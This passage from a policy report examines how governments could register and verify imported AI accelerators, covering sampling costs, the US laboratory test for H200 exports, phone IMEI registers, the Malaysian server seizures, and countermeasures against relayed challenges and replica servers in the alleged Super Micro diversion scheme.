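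But the accelerators come in servers of eight. A random sample of 260 accelerators would be spread over about 114 of the 125 servers, so the inspectors would unpack nearly all the servers and still leave most of the accelerators unchecked. Picking servers at random and challenging all eight accelerators in each is much more efficient. The result then depends on whether the bad accelerators are in ten different servers, or whether someone replaced one complete server and two accelerators in another.

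| Plan | Servers to start | Accelerators challenged | Chance of a catch, bad ones in ten servers | Chance of a catch, bad ones in two servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random accelerators | About 42 | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| 260 random accelerators | About 114 | 260 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 random servers | 6 | 48 | 40% | 9% |
| 32 random servers | 32 | 256 | 95% | 45% |
| 97 random servers | 97 | 776 | Nearly 100% | 95% |
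| Every server | 125 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

If the bad accelerators are in ten servers, checking 32 servers is as good as checking 260 random accelerators and requires less than a third of the unpacking. If they are in two servers, the same check misses them more often than not. A smuggler would probably prefer to replace whole servers, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, because removing single accelerators means opening more machines. An inspectorate should therefore plan for bad accelerators concentrated in a few servers, as in the last column of the table.

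The required sample size also depends on how many bad accelerators the inspectorate is worried about. If two of the 1,000 were bad, a random sample of 260 would catch at least one of them only 45% of the time.

Sampling has a more basic drawback for enrolment, because a registry needs every accelerator's key. If the inspectors check 32 servers, they can confirm 256 keys, and the other 744 entries come only from the manifest. The registry could mark these as unconfirmed and require the operator to have the accelerators answer a challenge once they are running in the data centre. That would be reasonable for an importer with a good record.

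### Bench time and cost

There don't seem to be published timings for such a check, so the figures below are assumptions for one server with eight accelerators.

| Task | Time on the bench | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack the server, connect the cables | 40 minutes | 2 |
| Start it from the inspectors' drive | 20 minutes | None, as staff can work on another server |
| Challenge the TPM and accelerators, compare with the manifest | 10 minutes | 1 |
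| Open the lid, check labels, take photographs | 20 minutes | 2 |
| Close, repack and seal | 30 minutes | 2 |

Each server occupies a bench for two hours and needs 190 minutes of staff time, so 125 servers need 250 bench hours and about 400 staff hours. With four benches running eight hours a day, the work takes eight working days, or just over three working weeks if everything takes twice as long. Checking 32 servers would take about 100 staff hours and two working days.

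If staff cost $60 an hour, which is also an assumption, the full check costs about $24,000, or $24 per accelerator. Grunewald and Aarne's cost estimates imply a price of about $50,000 per AI chip, so the shipment's accelerators are worth about $50 million. The labour costs about 0.05% of that.

The delay costs more than the labour. If the owner pays 10% a year on the money tied up in the accelerators, holding all of them for eight days costs about $110,000. Customs can halve this by releasing each server as soon as it passes. If it checks only 32 servers, it has to hold the whole shipment until it finishes, but that takes only two days and costs about $27,000. Counting labour and delay, checking the sample instead of every server saves about $45,000, or 0.09% of the value of the accelerators. That saving seems too small to justify leaving 744 entries unconfirmed.

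The cheapest option is to inspect the servers at the data centre, where the operator's staff would unpack them anyway. That leaves only the challenge and the look inside, which take about 50 staff minutes per server, or 104 hours for all 125. Inspecting there adds almost no delay.

Enrolment is expensive compared with later inspections. Grunewald and Aarne estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visit sites with more chips more often. They put the cost at up to about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip and roughly $3,000 per inspection. An auditor could make about eight such visits for the price of enrolling the example shipment. But inspectors need a reliable list of which chips should be at each site, and enrolment provides one.

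### Chips already in the country

A registry that covers only new imports would at first leave out most of the accelerators in the country. The government could add the existing ones by setting a deadline for owners to declare them. The United States included a similar transition in its November 2026 rule requiring licences when data centres provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Existing arrangements have 90 days to comply, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

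Accelerators in a working data centre don't need to go back to a warehouse. The operator can run the registry's software, and the registry then sends a nonce over the network to each accelerator and stores the key with a note that the owner declared it. This proves that the accelerator exists and that the operator can reach it, but not that it is in the declared building. Inspectors could visit a random selection of sites to confirm the locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining a registry with measurements of how quickly chips respond from a distance. At a site without outside connections, inspectors would have to take the inventory in person.

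Smugglers could also abuse late declarations by bringing in accelerators without enrolling them and then declaring them as old stock. The registry can catch the simplest cases by asking the chipmaker when it sold the accelerator, since one sold after the scheme began can't be old stock. This check doesn't work for an older accelerator bought second-hand abroad, so the registry should also ask for the original import papers.

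Officials can estimate how many accelerators are missing by comparing the declarations with sales records. Avellar and Grunewald warn that US export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is on site now. If, for example, these records show 20,000 accelerators sent to the country over three years and owners declare 17,500, breakdowns would explain only a small part of the gap. In a study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be 90 a year for 20,000 accelerators. Officials would then trace the remaining serial numbers to their first buyers and ask what happened to the accelerators. Some may be in storage, and others may have left the country.

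The penalty for a missed deadline should be mild at first, because an owner who expects to lose an undeclared accelerator has a strong reason to keep hiding it. Later the government could ban companies from reselling or repairing unregistered accelerators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests cutting off firmware updates and cloud infrastructure access for owners who don't comply, though that would need the chipmakers' help.

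A government can also reduce the work by leaving out less capable chips. Johari said that Malaysia's disclosure rules would cover only GPUs under US export controls, The Straits Times reports. This boundary is convenient, but whenever the US changes its list, a registry would have to add or drop chips that haven't changed hands. Chips imported before enrollment began become less of a problem over time as long as new imports are enrolled, because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to If Anyone Builds It.

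## What border tests and device registers already do

Enrolling AI chips at import is untried, but governments already do parts of the work. The United States requires an independent laboratory to test the chips it lets companies sell to China. Turkey, Pakistan and India register mobile phones by number when the phones enter the country. Malaysian customs officers, who have no chip register to consult, have seized AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport.

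### How the US laboratory test works

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, began deciding case by case whether to license exports of certain AI chips from the United States to customers in China and Macau. It had previously presumed that it would refuse. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the new policy covers chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it calculates with. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X are both under the limits. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 750 H200s total 12 million TPP, or about 16,000 each.

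An exporter that wants this treatment has to send every shipment through a laboratory:

1. The exporter applies for a licence. It states how many chips of the model it has shipped to customers in the United States, and gives five specifications: TPP, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of the chip's outside connections, the capacity of the memory in its package, and peak power consumption.
2. It gives BIS the laboratory's name and US address.
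3. The laboratory reviews the shipment in the United States.
4. The laboratory gives the exporter a certificate which confirms that the capabilities in the application are accurate.
5. The exporter files the certificate through BIS's online system before the chips leave the country.

The regulation refers to "every shipment" and doesn't mention sampling. The explanatory text that BIS published with it allows the laboratory to choose and test a representative sample of a batch. Neither gives a sample size, so the laboratory could presumably test 20 chips out of 10,000 and certify the whole shipment.

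Paragraph (dd)(3) of the rule has three conditions for the laboratory:

- Its headquarters are in the United States, and no company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, controls it.
- It has no ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the customer or any other party to the sale, and earns nothing from the export except its testing fee.
- It has the expertise to check the specifications.

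The exporter still chooses the laboratory and pays it. The rule describes no procedure for BIS to approve laboratories in advance, but BIS can disqualify one at any time for any reason. Exporters that use a disqualified laboratory lose the case-by-case treatment until they tell BIS they have chosen another. This gives exporters a reason to avoid laboratories with a poor reputation.

One weakness is that BIS receives the result only through the exporter. The paragraph doesn't require the laboratory to send BIS a copy or to report a failed test. If a shipment failed, the exporter could take it to a second laboratory and file only the favourable certificate. BIS intends to check parts of each application by whatever method it considers appropriate, which could include phoning the laboratory. Having the laboratory send BIS every result, including failures, would be more dependable.

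The route through the United States is also meant to raise revenue. NVIDIA's chips come from Taiwan, and sending them to a US laboratory first lets the government collect a 25% tariff, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out. Direct exports from Taiwan would avoid the tariff, and under the January rule they would still face a presumption of refusal.

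### What the laboratory's certificate endorses

In endorsement terms, the laboratory uses samples to make a claim about a model. It has to confirm that the TPP, both bandwidths and the memory capacity are at or below the figures in the application. Peak power isn't among the four figures the paragraph names, although the exporter has to state it.

The words "at or below" reflect an export-control office's concern that a chip may be more powerful than its papers state. If a seller passed off a faster model as H200s, a laboratory that tested one of the chips should notice. A counterfeit slower than an H200 would be under all four limits, and the laboratory could object only under the general requirement that the application be "accurate". Buyers worry that chips will be less powerful than their papers state, so the certificate is a poor guarantee of quality for them.

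According to the Bureau of Industry and Security press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the laboratory verifies the product's "performance and security". Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeats the phrase. But the rule lists only performance specifications. It doesn't require the laboratory to look for altered firmware, extracted keys or debugging functions left on, so the certificate is not a security endorsement.

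Paragraph (dd)(3) doesn't require the laboratory to record any information about individual chips, such as their serial numbers, their public keys or which ones it tested. BIS receives the number of units and a statement about the model. The paragraph also doesn't require the crates to be sealed between the laboratory and the aircraft, so someone could swap chips after the test without making the certificate false.

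If an American official later learns that a Chinese data centre has an H200, the certificate would be little help in finding out whether the chip came in under a licence, as the table shows.

| Question about that chip | Does the laboratory's certificate help? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model within the US limits? | Yes | The certificate is enough |
| Is this a genuine H200? | No | A fresh challenge, checked against NVIDIA's certificate |
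| Did it pass through the laboratory? | No | A list of the keys or serial numbers in the shipment |
| Did the laboratory test this one? | No | The laboratory's own notes, if it recorded serial numbers |
| Is it with the buyer named in the licence? | No | A list of chips for each buyer, and a visit |

A laboratory that starts a chip to measure its memory bandwidth could also read the chip's certificate and send it a challenge in the same session. Producing a signed list of keys for the sampled chips would therefore take almost no extra work. To cover the other chips, the laboratory would have to start every one, or the exporter would have to file NVIDIA's own list of serial numbers and keys. Even if nobody checked the list, officials could use it to match a chip they found abroad to a licence.

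### Which laboratories, and how many chips

Exporters have to name their laboratories to BIS, but US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Neither BIS nor NVIDIA seems to have published the laboratories' names or the number of chips that have passed. The public figures on chips shipped are hard to reconcile with one another.

On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August, when China was issuing import licences case by case. James adds that each company's US-licensed allowance is understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside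 the mainland.

NVIDIA then reported $2.4 billion in sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, from licensed products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company also announced it had stopped these shipments. NVIDIA gave no reason.

Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, but the $2.4 billion in sales would pay for only 96,000. NVIDIA may not yet have counted the waiting chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure may include orders or be wrong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any H200s that reached it legally from the United States should have been in shipments that a laboratory certified. BIS may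 have a much better count, since exporters file their shipments electronically. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the number of certified chips could be below 100,000 or several times that, and a laboratory may have tested only a tiny fraction of them.

The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers seems to have left the laboratory test unchanged. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), doesn't mention laboratories, and neither does the list of main changes in law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains the test, along with nine others, so an exporter should check the current wording of paragraph (dd). It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips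 going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A record of each chip would be most useful for those licences, because BIS chose the five countries for their higher risk of diversion.

### Phone registers in Turkey, Pakistan and India

Among imported devices, governments have the most experience registering mobile phones. Every phone has an IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), a 15-digit number. The first eight digits identify the model, the next six identify the unit, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. The phone sends this number to the network on request, but no secret key protects it, so the network can't check whether it is true. A repair shop with the right software can copy one phone's number into another.

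Turkey's register, the oldest of the three, dates from a 2005 law, and its present provisions are in the Electronic Communications Law of 2008. Importers register their phones' identity numbers with the telecoms regulator, BTK. Travellers who bring a phone from abroad have to register it themselves and pay a fee, or the networks cut it off after 120 days. In 2025 the fee was more than 45,000 lira, over $1,000 at the time, so copying a registered phone's number onto an unregistered one could save the owner more than many phones cost.

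Pakistan's telecoms authority started its Device Identification, Registration and Blocking System at the end of 2018, under regulations it had issued shortly before. Commercial importers need a certificate of compliance from the authority before customs will clear their phones, and travellers have 60 days to register a phone and pay the duty. By the authority's count, in its first few years the system blocked more than 20 million fake or replica phones and over half a million with duplicated identity numbers, though the second figure includes only the duplicates it detected. Shops have since sold "patched" phones, which are expensive smuggled models that transmit the identity number of a cheap phone on which somebody has paid duty.

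India amended its rules on IMEI tampering in 2022. Since January 2023, an importer has had to register each phone's IMEI on a government portal before the phone enters the country, even if it is only for testing or research. The portal issues a certificate for the importer to show at customs. The government reported blocking more than four million lost or stolen phones by late 2025. That figure shows that the networks act on the register, but it is weak evidence about imports, since it depends on how many people report a theft.

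The best-known Indian case of IMEI duplication came before the import rule. In 2020, police in the northern city of Meerut found more than 13,500 phones using the same IMEI. A register that only checked whether a number was valid would have accepted all of them.

### What a chip register can learn from phones

When two phones have the same number, the register can show that at least one is a copy but can't show which. Blocking the number would cut off the honest owner along with the others. Turkey asks for proof of purchase and ties the number to the owner's subscription, so that the networks accept the number only with that subscription. Pakistan did much the same for phones with irregular numbers that were already in use when its system started.

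This repair works because the SIM card contains a secret key, which it uses to answer a random challenge from the network before the phone is connected. Regulators relied on the SIM because the identifier printed in the phone was too easy to copy. An accelerator with its own device key can answer a challenge itself, so it doesn't need a separate part like the SIM, provided that the register records the key.

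A register of chip serial numbers would have the same problem as phone registers from the start. Suppose an operator legally imports 1,000 accelerators, and customs records only their serial numbers. The operator then smuggles in another 100 and alters their labels and firmware to repeat the numbers of 100 registered accelerators at another site. Inspectors at either site would find every number in the register. They would discover the fraud only if they compared the two sites, and even then they would have to work out which 100 were smuggled. If the register had the accelerators' keys, the smuggled ones would either answer a challenge with unregistered keys or fail it.

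The phone registers also show that once a government charges duty or blocks unregistered devices, valid numbers from cheap, broken or scrapped devices become worth buying. A chip register would create the same market, so it should mark an entry as closed when an accelerator is scrapped or exported, and reject that entry if it comes back. Keys make the trade harder because the buyer needs the old chip itself, not just its number.

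Phone registers work partly because phones need a network. A few licensed operators see nearly every phone in the country, can block any number overnight, and can notice when one number is active in two cities at once. An AI server can train a model without ever contacting a company that checks registers, so a missing or duplicated entry has no effect until somebody challenges the chip. For chips, the nearest substitutes for network checks are inspections, the chipmaker's control over firmware updates, and conditions in cloud companies' contracts, all of which reach fewer devices than a phone network does.

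### The servers seized at Kuala Lumpur

Registers and laboratory tests depend on companies to present their goods. On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, which the shipper had declared as "electronic components". The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) puts their value at 50 million ringgit, or about $12 million. The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another. Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transit or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, and this shipment had none.

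Customs believes that one smuggling network is behind this shipment and earlier ones. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that in June, officers at the same airport seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that the shipper had declared as "computer components". According to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, the network is linked to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The two seizures add up to about 102 million, so the other cases were probably small.

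The officers could establish from a physical inspection and the shipping papers how many servers there were, that they contained AI chips, that the declaration was false, and which Malaysian company had handled the shipment. They also estimated its value. They would not name the country the servers came from, the place where the chips were made or the destination, according to AFP's *Malaysia foils $12 mn AI chip smuggling bid*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* notes that the type of chip and the intended recipient had not been made public either. Customs may know more than it disclosed, since the investigation was still open.

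The October servers were worth about $400,000 each and the June servers about $180,000, so the two shipments probably contained different models or different numbers of accelerators. Customs officers shouldn't have to guess the hardware from prices. If they started one of the servers from their own drive and challenged its accelerators, the certificates would identify the chipmaker and the exact model. That would help settle whether the permit rule for US-origin chips applies.

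To trace the owner, the officers could ask the chipmaker for the name of the accelerators' first buyer. If the servers came with a platform certificate, it would identify the server maker, which has its own sales records. If the country of departure had enrolled the accelerators, its registry could show the last declared owner, who would then have to explain how the accelerators ended up in Kuala Lumpur described as "electronic components".

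A Malaysian import register might have missed both shipments, because it would cover goods that enter the country, and goods that change planes in a free trade zone are in transit. A register could also cover transit, as Malaysia's permit rule already does, but the false declaration would still have kept the servers out of it, and only an inspection found them.

A register is also useful after a seizure. While customs holds the accelerators, it can challenge each one, enter its key in the register and mark the entry as seized. Some may later disappear from the evidence store or be returned by a court. If they then turn up in a data centre that claims to have bought them new, a verifier who checks the register will see that they were seized.

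## Keeping one physical machine tied to one registry entry

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men associated with the server maker Super Micro. They allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers in 2024 and 2025, then sent large numbers of them to China without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, in the company's warehouses to make it look as if it still owned the real ones.

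The replicas allegedly stood in for real servers when the manufacturer audited its customer in August 2025, and again when the US Commerce Department inspected the customer. Before the department's inspection, one of the accused and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an account of the indictment, dates the inspection to December 2025 and adds that the accused helped to produce false leases to make it seem that the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

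Some customers had apparently duplicated servers' serial numbers before, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, which relays an earlier report by The Information. The article also mentions five people involved in smuggling who said they had got past Super Micro's inspections.

### Where the case and the checks stand

Much of this is still allegation. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker whom prosecutors link to the hair dryer, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists his four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes it hard to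 doubt that there was a scheme, but it doesn't settle every detail in the indictment.

Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The third man, a former manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

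Companies have since tightened their checks, though mostly on customers rather than machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, citing unnamed sources in the Financial Times, reports that NVIDIA cut its list of approved customers in Asia by more than half, sent staff to data centres, checked contracts and interviewed end users. Such visits would expose a shell company, but they would expose a replica server only if the visitors started the machines, which the article doesn't mention. Supermicro (2026) announced dismissals and adopted its independent directors' recommendations on export compliance, but gave no details of how it now confirms that a customer's server is real.

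Congress may soon require more. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would require a mechanism for detecting diverted chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations (signed assurances) and signals that reveal a chip's location. Prosecutors describe a customer that gave many false assurances, so the act would achieve little if the Commerce Department accepted attestations alone.

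### What a powered-up challenge would have exposed

An inspector who switched on one of the replicas would have exposed it before any cryptographic check began. If inspectors routinely started servers, smugglers would presumably build better replicas. The table shows which step would expose each kind of replica, assuming the register contains the hashes of the accelerators' permanent keys.

| What stands in for the 37th server | Step that exposes it |
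|---|---|
| An empty or non-working replica | Starting it |
| A working server with cheap accelerators and X1 labels | Checking the certificate chain, which is missing or belongs to another model |
| A working server whose accelerators present copied X1 certificates | The challenge, because the accelerators can't sign the nonce |
| A server with genuine X1 accelerators from another shipment | Looking up the keys, which aren't in the entries for the 37th server |
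| A replica with a hidden computer that forwards the challenge to the real accelerators | None of these |

Inspectors would have needed to sample very few boxes to expose the replicas in the indictment. If half the boxes in a warehouse contain replicas, an inspector who tries to start the servers in five randomly chosen boxes has a 97% chance of finding at least one replica. The inspector has to choose the boxes, because a customer hiding replicas will pick a real server to demonstrate.

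### When the right reply comes from the wrong place

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of a powered-up challenge. A correct reply proves that the private key exists and that the nonce reached it, but not that the key is in the machine in front of the inspector, because the signature doesn't depend on where the chip is.

Suppose the operator has sent the real 37th server to an affiliate abroad and put a replica in the rack. The replica contains a small computer with a mobile modem. When the inspector plugs in a cable and sends a nonce, the small computer forwards it to the affiliate's hall, where accelerator 0640 signs it, and the reply comes back through the modem. The certificate chain is valid, the nonce is fresh, and the key matches the register, so the check passes even though the server is abroad.

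Bryan Parno, a computer scientist, described the same weakness for TPMs in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack. In his version, malicious software on a computer passes the owner's challenge to a TPM that the attacker controls elsewhere. The owner concludes that the computer is in good order, although the answer describes another machine.

The indictment doesn't describe a relay, which was unnecessary while inspectors were identifying servers by their stickers. A relay also needs help from whoever has the real servers, because they have to be switched on and connected on the day of the inspection. A smuggler would get that help from a sister company, but might not get it from strangers who had bought the servers.

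### Tying the reply to the box

A cheap first measure is to print a hash of each accelerator's key on its casing. Parno discussed a similar label for TPMs. An inspector can then find the right registry entry without trusting the server's software, and staff can tell which of eight identical accelerators to remove. A full 256-bit hash fits in a square barcode, but people will also want a short version they can read aloud. Eight hexadecimal characters are too few, because they allow only about 4.3 billion codes, and in a country with 20,000 accelerators there is a 5% chance that at least two share a code. Twelve characters make a clash very unlikely.

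A hair dryer can loosen a label printed with a hash as easily as one printed with a serial number. An engraved hash would be harder to move. American arms-control researchers developed missile tags made of reflective particles in clear resin, whose random pattern is very hard to copy. An inspector could photograph such a tag at enrolment and check it against the photograph later. The tag identifies only the casing, not the chip inside.

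#### A direct cable with a time limit

Against a relay, the inspector can isolate the server and search it for transmitters, as at import. A time limit helps to catch a transmitter that the search missed. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so every 100 km between the replica and the real accelerator adds at least one millisecond to the round trip. If the reply takes *T* milliseconds and the accelerator needs at least *s* milliseconds to sign, the accelerator is at most this far away:

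*d* = 100 km × (*T* − *s*)

If signing takes 20 milliseconds, a reply after 20.5 milliseconds puts the accelerator within 50 km. If the replica were in Kuala Lumpur and the real accelerator in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the reply would take at least 45 milliseconds.

The result depends on how well the inspector knows the signing time, *s*. If the inspector assumes 20 milliseconds and the accelerator can sign in 15, the real distance could be 500 km greater than calculated. The SPDM standard lets a device declare how long its cryptographic operations may take, but that is a maximum, used by software to decide when to stop waiting. The inspector needs the minimum and could measure it at enrolment. The cheat can't use a faster chip, because only accelerator 0640 has the right key, so the remaining risk is that someone makes 0640 sign faster.

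A time limit can't detect a relay from the building next door, because one kilometre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond, far less than the normal variation in signing times. In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed timing an exchange of single bits, which the device returns almost instantly, and leaving the slow signature outside the timed part. No AI accelerator seems to support this, so for now, finding nearby relays depends on the search for other cables and antennas.

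The inspector could also have the eight accelerators run a heavy computation in short bursts, at moments the inspector chooses, and watch a power meter on the server's supply. Eight large accelerators draw several kilowatts, so a server whose power draw barely rises while they are supposedly working is suspicious. A cheat could install heaters that follow the same pattern, but that would make the replica expensive to build.

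#### Seals

A numbered seal on the lid links the server being inspected to the one that inspectors enrolled. If the seal is intact and its number matches the registry entry, the inspector has some reason to think that nobody has opened the server since enrollment. To pass off a replica, a cheater would have to copy the seal or move the real one.

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested more than 200 seal designs, including some used for nuclear material. One practised person with simple tools could defeat them, usually within minutes. But inspectors who knew what an attack looked like could often spot the traces, so training inspectors may matter more than buying expensive seals.

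Ordinary maintenance can also break seals. Technicians can usually replace drives and power supplies without opening the lid, but they have to open it, and break the seal, to replace an accelerator. Unless someone the register recognises then applies a new seal and reports its number, broken seals will soon be so common that they no longer alarm anyone.

#### Fingerprints of the silicon

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between the transistors of any two chips. These differences affect whether a memory cell starts as 0 or 1, how fast a circuit switches and where errors occur under stress. An inspector could measure the resulting pattern at enrolment and again at a later visit. If someone has copied the key of accelerator 0640 into another chip, the pattern will differ even though the key matches.

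Memory fingerprinting has been tested only on hardware other than AI accelerators. In 2015, researchers found usable fingerprints in the memory of an older NVIDIA graphics card. In 2023, a group at the University of California, Davis, identified about 100 memory modules for ordinary computers with 99.91% accuracy by provoking errors in them and recording where the errors fell. A measurement took as little as ten seconds, and accuracy didn't drop over ten days. If the method worked equally well on 1,000 accelerators, an inspector would misidentify about one per inventory, which would be good enough for choosing which accelerators to check again.

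A registry needs fingerprints that stay stable for years while the chips run hot and age, but the Davis group tested for only ten days. Modern accelerators may also correct errors or clear their memory before outside software can read anything. If the inspector takes the measurement through the server's software, a relay can forward it like any other message. A probe held against the chip would avoid relaying, but no one seems to have published accuracy figures for probes on AI accelerators.

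None of these measures makes the key itself safer, and a well-equipped laboratory with enough time might be able to extract it from the chip.

### Location checks and surprise visits

Between visits, officials can apply the distance formula remotely. Trusted computers in known places, often called landmarks, send nonces to the accelerator over the internet and time the replies. Each reply puts the accelerator within a circle around the landmark. Detours and congestion only make the circles larger, so if the checker's value for *s* is right, an accelerator can't appear closer than it is. An accelerator moved to Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur if a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply too late.

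In experiments on ordinary computers in the mid-2000s, one such method located half the machines in Western Europe to within about 25 km and half of those in the United States to within about 100 km. That is precise enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building. Nobody in the experiments was trying to hide a machine's location, and there were many landmarks nearby.

IAPS considers delay-based schemes the most promising way to verify chips' locations. It estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This is cheap compared with the other methods, but the estimate comes from a paper study rather than a trial. The industry is less optimistic in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and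 potentially infeasible".

In private, NVIDIA may agree with IAPS. Congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster co-sponsors the act, so his account is weak evidence on its own.

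Sites without outside connections need visits that operators can't predict. The House committee's version of the act allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training and describes the post as not deeply researched, but the objection is sound. An operator who knows the date can borrow the missing servers back for a week, or prepare replicas like those in the indictment, which took time to make.

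Avellar and Grunewald allow 24 to 48 hours for presenting chosen chips at an embassy, which might be enough time to fly a few accelerators back from a neighbouring country but would hardly be enough for 1,000. A surprise visit needs to give the operator only enough time to open the gate. If inspectors have a 1 in 12 chance of visiting a site in any given month, they have a 41% chance of arriving within six months of a diversion and a 65% chance within a year.

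The table shows what each method adds to an ordinary challenge against three kinds of fraud.

| Method | Relay from the next building | Relay from abroad | Copied key in another chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key hash on the casing | No help | No help | No help |
| Inspector's cable, all others unplugged | Blocks it, unless there is a hidden transmitter | Blocks it, unless there is a hidden transmitter | No help |
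| Time limit on the reply | No help | Detects it | Only if the copy is far away |
| Seal | Detects it if the cheat can't copy or move the seal | The same | The same |
| Silicon fingerprint | Detects it if taken with a probe | The same | Probably detects it |
| Delay check from landmarks | No help | Detects it | Only if the copy is far away |
| Surprise visit | Less time to prepare | Less time to prepare | Little help |

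For the example shipment, an inspector's cable, a time limit and unannounced dates would be a sensible minimum, because they need no new hardware in the accelerators. The key hash does not help against any of the three frauds, but it costs almost nothing and helps staff find one accelerator among eight more quickly.

### Repairs and delta platform certificates

A machine that passes every check at enrolment will gradually stop matching its registry entry as parts fail and technicians replace them. Delta platform certificates update the record.

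In version 1.1 of the format, each component in a delta has a status of added, modified or removed. When a technician replaces accelerator 0877 in the 37th server with 1204, the delta marks 0877 as removed and 1204 as added, and doesn't list the other parts. To find out what should be in the server today, the verifier starts with the server maker's list and applies each delta in turn.

If a delta is missing, the verifier has an outdated list and reports a mismatch for a server that is in order. Two deltas may also amend the same certificate, for example when two repair companies work from the server maker's original. A registry can prevent this by accepting a new delta only if it refers to the latest one on file. After several repairs, it is easier to have someone inspect the server and sign a complete new list.

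The Trusted Computing Group lets anyone sign a delta, so a registry needs a policy on whose deltas to accept. A good rule is to accept each statement from whoever saw the event, and to ask for another party's signature as well when the first party could gain by lying.

| Event | Who saw it | What the register should require |
|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a faulty accelerator | The repair company | Its signed delta, a challenge to the new accelerator, and the chipmaker's confirmation that it received the old one |
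| The operator moves an accelerator to another of its servers | The operator | A delta for each of the two servers, and a challenge to the accelerator in its new place |
| A technician replaces the mainboard, including the TPM | The repair company | A new platform certificate, and a challenge to all eight accelerators |
| The operator puts an accelerator into storage as a spare | The operator | A note of the shelf, and a test on the inspector's own machine at the next visit |

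When a repair replaces the mainboard and the TPM with it, the platform certificate no longer matches the server, although none of the accelerators has moved. An official who counts accelerators should therefore give each one its own entry and record the server as a detail of that entry, so that the entries for the eight accelerators stay valid after the repair.

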